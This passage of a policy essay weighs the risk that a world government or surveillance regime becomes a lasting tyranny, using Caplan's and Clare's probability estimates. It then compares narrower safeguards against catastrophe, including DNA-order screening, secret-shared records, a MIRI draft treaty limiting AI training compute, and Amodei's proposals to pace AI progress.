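Caplan's history can also be read differently. Stalin's terror had killed many high officials, so his successors had good reason to end it regardless of what they knew about life in the West. Officials of a world regime would have the same reason, and might turn the regime into an ordinary dictatorship, which would still be bad but much less so. They could also compare their world with the past, unless the regime managed to erase it. And a world state would still have regions and armies that could fight one another, which is roughly how Kant expected it to end. A world regime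 would have no foreign enemies or foreign examples to worry about, but its rulers might not stay united. Caplan warns that there are very few cases to learn from, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as basically one.

A captured institution might also be bad at its original task. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Maxwell Tabarrok's essay, mentioned earlier, objects more generally that states are themselves a source of catastrophe. Caplan's figures support this. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, far more than any terrorist group has, and 30 million of them died in the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward. Bostrom could answer that many of the dangers states create, including nuclear arsenals, come from rivalry, which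 a world authority would end, but ending rivalry would not end man-made famines. If Ćirković is also right that repression creates people who want destruction, which he calls the "Ye Wenjie effect", the regime would keep producing plotters and could use them to justify its rule.

### Tyranny without a protective institution

Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied in a footnote to his chapter that any world government would start out democratic, and that the danger lay in what it became later. Bostrom also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before that country could rearrange world politics.

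Clare takes the second possibility much more seriously. He writes in his profile for 80,000 Hours that a state with far better AI than its rivals might become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. This is the best answer to Caplan, who wants to keep many independent countries as a safeguard against world tyranny. If those countries race to build advanced AI and one of them wins decisively, the safeguard disappears without anyone having founded a world government. An agreement strong enough to stop the race might therefore keep the other countries independent.

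The research on emergencies suggests that powers granted in a crisis are especially risky for democracy, which gives some support to Bostrom's argument that a surveillance system built in calm times might forestall a worse one. But Hungary's parliament rewrote the rules at the start of the pandemic, and a frightened parliament could do the same to the safeguards on an existing surveillance system. The forestalling argument therefore works only if the safeguards are harder to change than ordinary law, or if the early system is good enough to prevent the crisis. Bostrom adds that protection against mass destruction might justify the project even if it increased the overall risk of totalitarianism. Caplan agrees that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action. But he doubts that premise, because so many problems that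 people once called intolerable turned out to be bearable or solved themselves.

### What are the odds?

Clare estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. He gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries to achieve it, and a 5% chance that they succeed, which comes to about 0.3%. This is about a hundred times higher than the result of an earlier version of the calculation, which used different steps: a 10% chance that an AI system gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that it can entrench itself forever. That came to 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000.

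Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His figures are below, with the chance per century that each would imply if the risk were constant.

| Caplan's assumption | Within 1,000 years | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% | 0.5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% | 0.01% |
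| The number of countries falls to one | 25% | 2.8% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, left to parents | 3% | 0.3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% | 1.0% |

In his newsletter piece for 80,000 Hours, Clare put the risk at "much less than 1%" and noted that others had gone as high as 5%. Most of that gap comes from the different time spans. Per century, Caplan's overall estimate is 0.5% and Clare's is 0.3%. Those are close for guesses of this kind, although the two define the outcome differently. Caplan wrote on the website Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, and that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

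Clare's 0.3% estimate doesn't apply to a world government. He says his figure for success is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, and a captured world government would face no other states. If the chance of success were 50% instead of 5%, the same multiplication would give 3.1%. An attempt might be less likely, though, because a world with one government has fewer rulers who could make one. Resistance from other states is less certain than Clare assumes, since dictatorships sometimes help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War.

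Caplan's conditional figures are more useful here because they allow a rough break-even calculation. Under a world government, a 25% risk of permanent totalitarianism over ten centuries is about 2.8% per century at a constant rate (the tenth root of 0.75 is about 0.972). If the number of countries does not fall, the risk is only 0.01% per century. On these figures, a world government would have to cut the risk of equally bad catastrophes by about 2.8 percentage points per century to be worth having. If those catastrophes had a 10% chance each century, it would need to reduce that to about 7.2%. If they had a 2% chance, even preventing all of them would not be enough.

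The assumption that the catastrophe and the tyranny would be equally bad matters a good deal. Caplan thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, whereas Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of humanity. Preventing a disaster near that threshold would offset only part of the harm of a tyranny lasting a thousand years.

The 2.8% is also probably too low for a world government that already exists. Caplan's 25% applies if the number of countries falls to one at some point in the next thousand years, and he does not say when. If that took 500 years, the whole risk would fall in the remaining five centuries, at about 5.6% per century. On the other hand, a tyrant would presumably have conquered the world in some of the futures with only one country, and the risk in those futures is a poor guide to the risk from an institution that states create by agreement.

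Caplan's numbers do not fit his own text very well either. If the risk is 25% under a single country and 5% overall, as he estimates, the chance of ending up with a single country can be at most 20%. Yet he writes that world government seems "likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means a chance of more than 50%, his overall estimate should be above 12.5%. He may have meant a world government under which countries survive in name, but then his 25% would not apply to that case.

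Caplan defends putting numbers on such risks because doing so makes disagreements clear and forces people to update consistently, and his own figures did at least make this inconsistency visible. But no world government has ever existed, so nobody can check his estimates against a track record. If his 25% were really 2.5%, the break-even point would drop from 2.8 percentage points per century to about a quarter of a point, and we can't tell from a few twentieth-century dictatorships which figure is closer.

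## Can catastrophes be prevented without creating the means of world rule?

By Caplan's figures, a world government would have to prevent a great deal of catastrophic harm to be worth the risk of tyranny. Narrower measures might give much of the same protection while giving a tyrant far less power. To compare these measures, it helps to ask what each one monitors, who can enforce it, what would stop someone from seizing control of it, and which catastrophes it doesn't cover.

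### Checks on laboratories and DNA orders

For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some kinds of laboratory, licences for amateur "biohackers", and tighter limits on access to some of the newest instruments and information. Most specifically, he suggests that governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

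The company could then compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens, look into the customer, and refuse or report suspicious orders. This screening covers purchases of one product, whereas Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would film everybody all day. An ordinary licensing agency could enforce the rules by closing companies that ignored them. A dictator who seized the agency could use it to harass biologists, but not to find out who attends opposition meetings.

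Bostrom calls such controls partial protection, and the gaps are large. Screening can miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has catalogued, or short pieces that a customer orders from several companies and joins later. It does not stop a government that makes pathogens in its own military laboratories. A single country with lax rules could also supply customers everywhere, so most of the world would have to adopt the same standard. States would still give up much less by adopting it than by opening all their laboratories to foreign inspectors.

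### Records that nobody can open alone

A list of everyone who buys DNA could still be misused. Structured transparency means designing a system to release only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, and only if several independent parties consent.

Suppose a DNA company encrypts each customer's record with its own key, splits the key among five holders and deletes its copy. The holders are a court, a health agency, a data-protection authority, a scientific academy and an inspectorate based abroad. Any three of them can open the record together. A standard technique called secret sharing makes this possible. The key is a number, and the company draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so three holders can work out where it crosses the axis. Two points are compatible with any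 crossing, so two holders learn nothing. (Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, which leaves every key equally likely.)

Suppose a hospital finds an unfamiliar virus with an artificial-looking stretch of DNA. An investigator asks whether anyone has ordered that stretch in the past two years, and the software returns an order number but no name. To get the name, the investigator has to persuade three of the holders to open that record, while the other records stay closed.

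If each holder had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single holder. But a ruler who appoints the judges, runs the health agency and funds the academy already controls three shares, and the foreign inspectorate can do nothing about it. If one ruler controls all five holders, dividing the shares among them gives no protection. Such a ruler could also order the company to keep unencrypted copies from then on. Structured transparency therefore protects well against a corrupt official but poorly against a regime that has already captured the state. Having to capture several institutions might still slow a would-be dictator down and alert others. A world government would be the hardest case, because no holder would be outside its jurisdiction.

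More holders would make abuse harder but would also slow a genuine investigation, which matters if a pathogen is already spreading. The system can also reveal only what somebody has recorded, so a plotter who never places an order does not appear in it.

### Better defences and a map of the urn

Defensive technology can protect people without monitoring them. The technologist Vitalik Buterin uses the name "defensive accelerationism" for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Bostrom's related principle of differential technological development also involves slowing down dangerous technologies, so that protective ones arrive first. A government can fund better masks without any power over other countries, but it needs that power to slow down their research.

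Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours lists cybersecurity tools, encryption, software that detects manipulative content, and advanced protective equipment as possible defences. He adds that some could also help oppressors. Encryption that hides dissidents from the secret police can hide criminals from ordinary police as well. A totalitarian government could use good cybersecurity to block a multilateral attempt to disrupt a dangerous AI project on its territory. The objection is much weaker for protective equipment, which would be hard to use against its wearers and would make threats of biological attack less effective.

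Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that defences may also arrive too late, because attackers may get capable AI before anyone has secured their targets, even where defence would eventually win. They expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against.

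Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a random draw from an urn, when people could identify the dangerous technologies, the "black balls", in advance and choose not to develop them. He proposes a map like the "tech tree" of a strategy game, showing which inventions lead to which others and where the dangers lie. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who does not know every detail of every part but knows what the groups of parts do and which are likely to fail. He cites a method, applied by other researchers to the aerospace industry, that scores technologies on several conflicting criteria and combines the scores in a way that allows for vague judgements.

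Ćirković anticipates the objection that the problem is too complex, and answers that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte, for example, thought nobody would ever know the chemical composition of distant stars. But these examples also show how badly clever people forecast science, and the map would require them to forecast it well. The aerospace method ranks options that somebody has already thought of, whereas the worst black balls may be technologies that nobody has thought of yet. A really good map would also show attackers what to pursue, which was Szilard's problem in Bostrom's story. A rough map could help governments decide where to put targeted controls, but somebody would still have to stop everyone from pursuing the dangerous lines of research it identified.

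### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plans for worldwide enforcement now concern superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in building a system that could overpower its own security forces. He thinks a ban is enforceable because advanced AI depends on a few companies: Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images.

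Under Miotti's treaty, member countries would prevent anyone from building superintelligence on their territory and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to build it. He compares this with nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine states now have nuclear weapons, and Miotti himself thinks a single superintelligence could be enough to cause disaster.

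Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Under their draft agreement, developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and could not carry out runs above 10²⁴ at all. Companies had already passed that upper limit when the draft appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.

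An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A technical body under it would track chips and could pause training runs. Monitored runs would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Countries could demand inspections at short notice. They could also impose sanctions on anyone still trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. The council would review any such attacks.

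The two vetoes are the main safeguard against capture. Neither Washington nor Beijing could use the technical body against the other, but together they could decide who else gets advanced computing. Caplan's warning about a world divided between a few totalitarian states would apply if both governments became totalitarian. The vetoes would also weaken enforcement. Since the council needs unanimity, either power could presumably block a finding against itself. Baruch wanted to prevent this when he proposed abolishing the veto for atomic violations. The other power would still have its own spies and weapons, and the right to withdraw after a year's notice. The draft stops well short of world government, so it cannot guarantee that a superpower will comply.

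Scher and colleagues concede that centralised computing, monitored training and tracking of researchers could all help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a serious reply, but it is in some tension with their belief that nobody is on track to make superintelligence obedient in time. If they are right about that, the treaty mainly prevents extinction and does less for political freedom than the reply suggests.

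Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a response to Miotti, objects that nobody can ban something that does not exist. The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem by limiting chips and training runs, which do exist. Setting the right limit is harder, since Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, raises the problem of cheating. A country that thinks it can build a superintelligence that serves it has an enormous incentive to break the treaty. He proposes a public agreement to punish cheats by more than they gained, partly to guide any superintelligence that cheating might produce. The deterrent would be weak in the most important case, where the cheat's system is stronger than everybody else and does what the cheat wants.

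### Why it matters how much computing a dangerous system needs

A treaty on large chip clusters can be enforced without intruding on most people. Inspectors would visit industrial buildings to check what the chips are being used for, and would not need to search homes or read private messages. The burden would fall mainly on AI researchers. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

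They want these restrictions because better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. The 16-chip limit leaves a wide margin at first. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. After four more years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could get the same result in about three weeks. To keep the original margin, inspectors would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would fall to the capacity of one ordinary home computer after about 3.5 to 4.5 years.

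At that point the treaty would either fail or require something close to the surveillance it was meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong even if it worked. Miotti also expects that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. A ban on research would slow the trend, but a single leak could undo much of the delay. The invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

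The draft also assumes that AI development stops before AI can do much of the research itself. Scher and colleagues write that if such a system already exists, governments would have to control how people *use* AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The least intrusive version of the treaty may therefore already be out of date.

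### Slowing down, or building it together

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, hopes that slowing AI progress by even a year or two, without halting it, would give safety research time to catch up. His September plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

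In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Governments could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

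A tyrant would gain little by capturing evaluators inside a few companies, since they can only observe and report. A government that can block training has more power, although courts and legislatures could limit it. The plan's main weakness is that it leaves the most powerful AI with a few companies and their governments, and Amodei wants to preserve the American lead. The plan might prevent an accident but leave Clare's "global domination" scenario possible. It also does little about developers in authoritarian states unless the third step succeeds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow China as well, because American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to draw on. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

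David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leading company does gain if rules freeze everyone's position or cost smaller rivals more. But the proposed rules would bind Anthropic too, and its interest in them does not make them wrong. The charge is more useful for testing the details of the rules. For example, evaluators are a weak check if the company they evaluate chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them, and a law could take those decisions away from the company.

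A joint international project would go further by ending the race between companies and countries. Before his treaty campaign, Miotti co-wrote one such proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits.

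Sharing benefits spreads wealth but not necessarily control. To share control, members could require several governments to approve each training run and each important use, and divide the keys to the model among them, as in the DNA example. These rules would matter more here than in any of the other designs, because whoever seized the project would have the world's best AI and no close competitor. The country that hosted the computers would have an obvious advantage. The plan makes the same trade-off as Baruch's atomic authority, removing the danger of a race by creating a monopoly.

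### What governments said in September 2026

Governments have become more open to the idea of slowing AI down, but not to a common authority. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, describes the opening week of the UN General Assembly. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of the AI company Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

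Trump's position rules out MIRI's treaty for now, since the United States would be one of its two founding members. Smaller steps are still possible. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which resembles an early stage in MIRI's suggested path to a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a national ban, and that the government called it the wrong approach.

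| Design | What it monitors | Who can enforce it | What limits capture | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and DNA controls | Some laboratories, staff and orders | National regulators | Narrow powers | State weapons programmes, unknown pathogens, lax countries |
| Structured transparency | Only what another system records | Several holders together | Independence of the holders | Anything unrecorded; a ruler who controls enough holders |
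| Defensive technology | Usually nothing | Nobody needs to | No central power | Attacks with no good defence, or none in time |
| Technology map | Research trends | Nobody, without further powers | No power of its own | Unforeseen inventions; known ones that nobody can stop |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Chips, large training runs, some researchers | The United States and China, with other members | Two vetoes | A superpower that breaks out; cheap training; non-AI risks |
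| Amodei's pacing plan | Leading AI companies | Companies now, governments later | Limited powers, national courts | Uncooperative states; concentrated power; non-AI risks |
| Joint AI project | All advanced AI development | Member states | Shared control, if it holds | Secret projects; seizure by a host or insider; non-AI risks |
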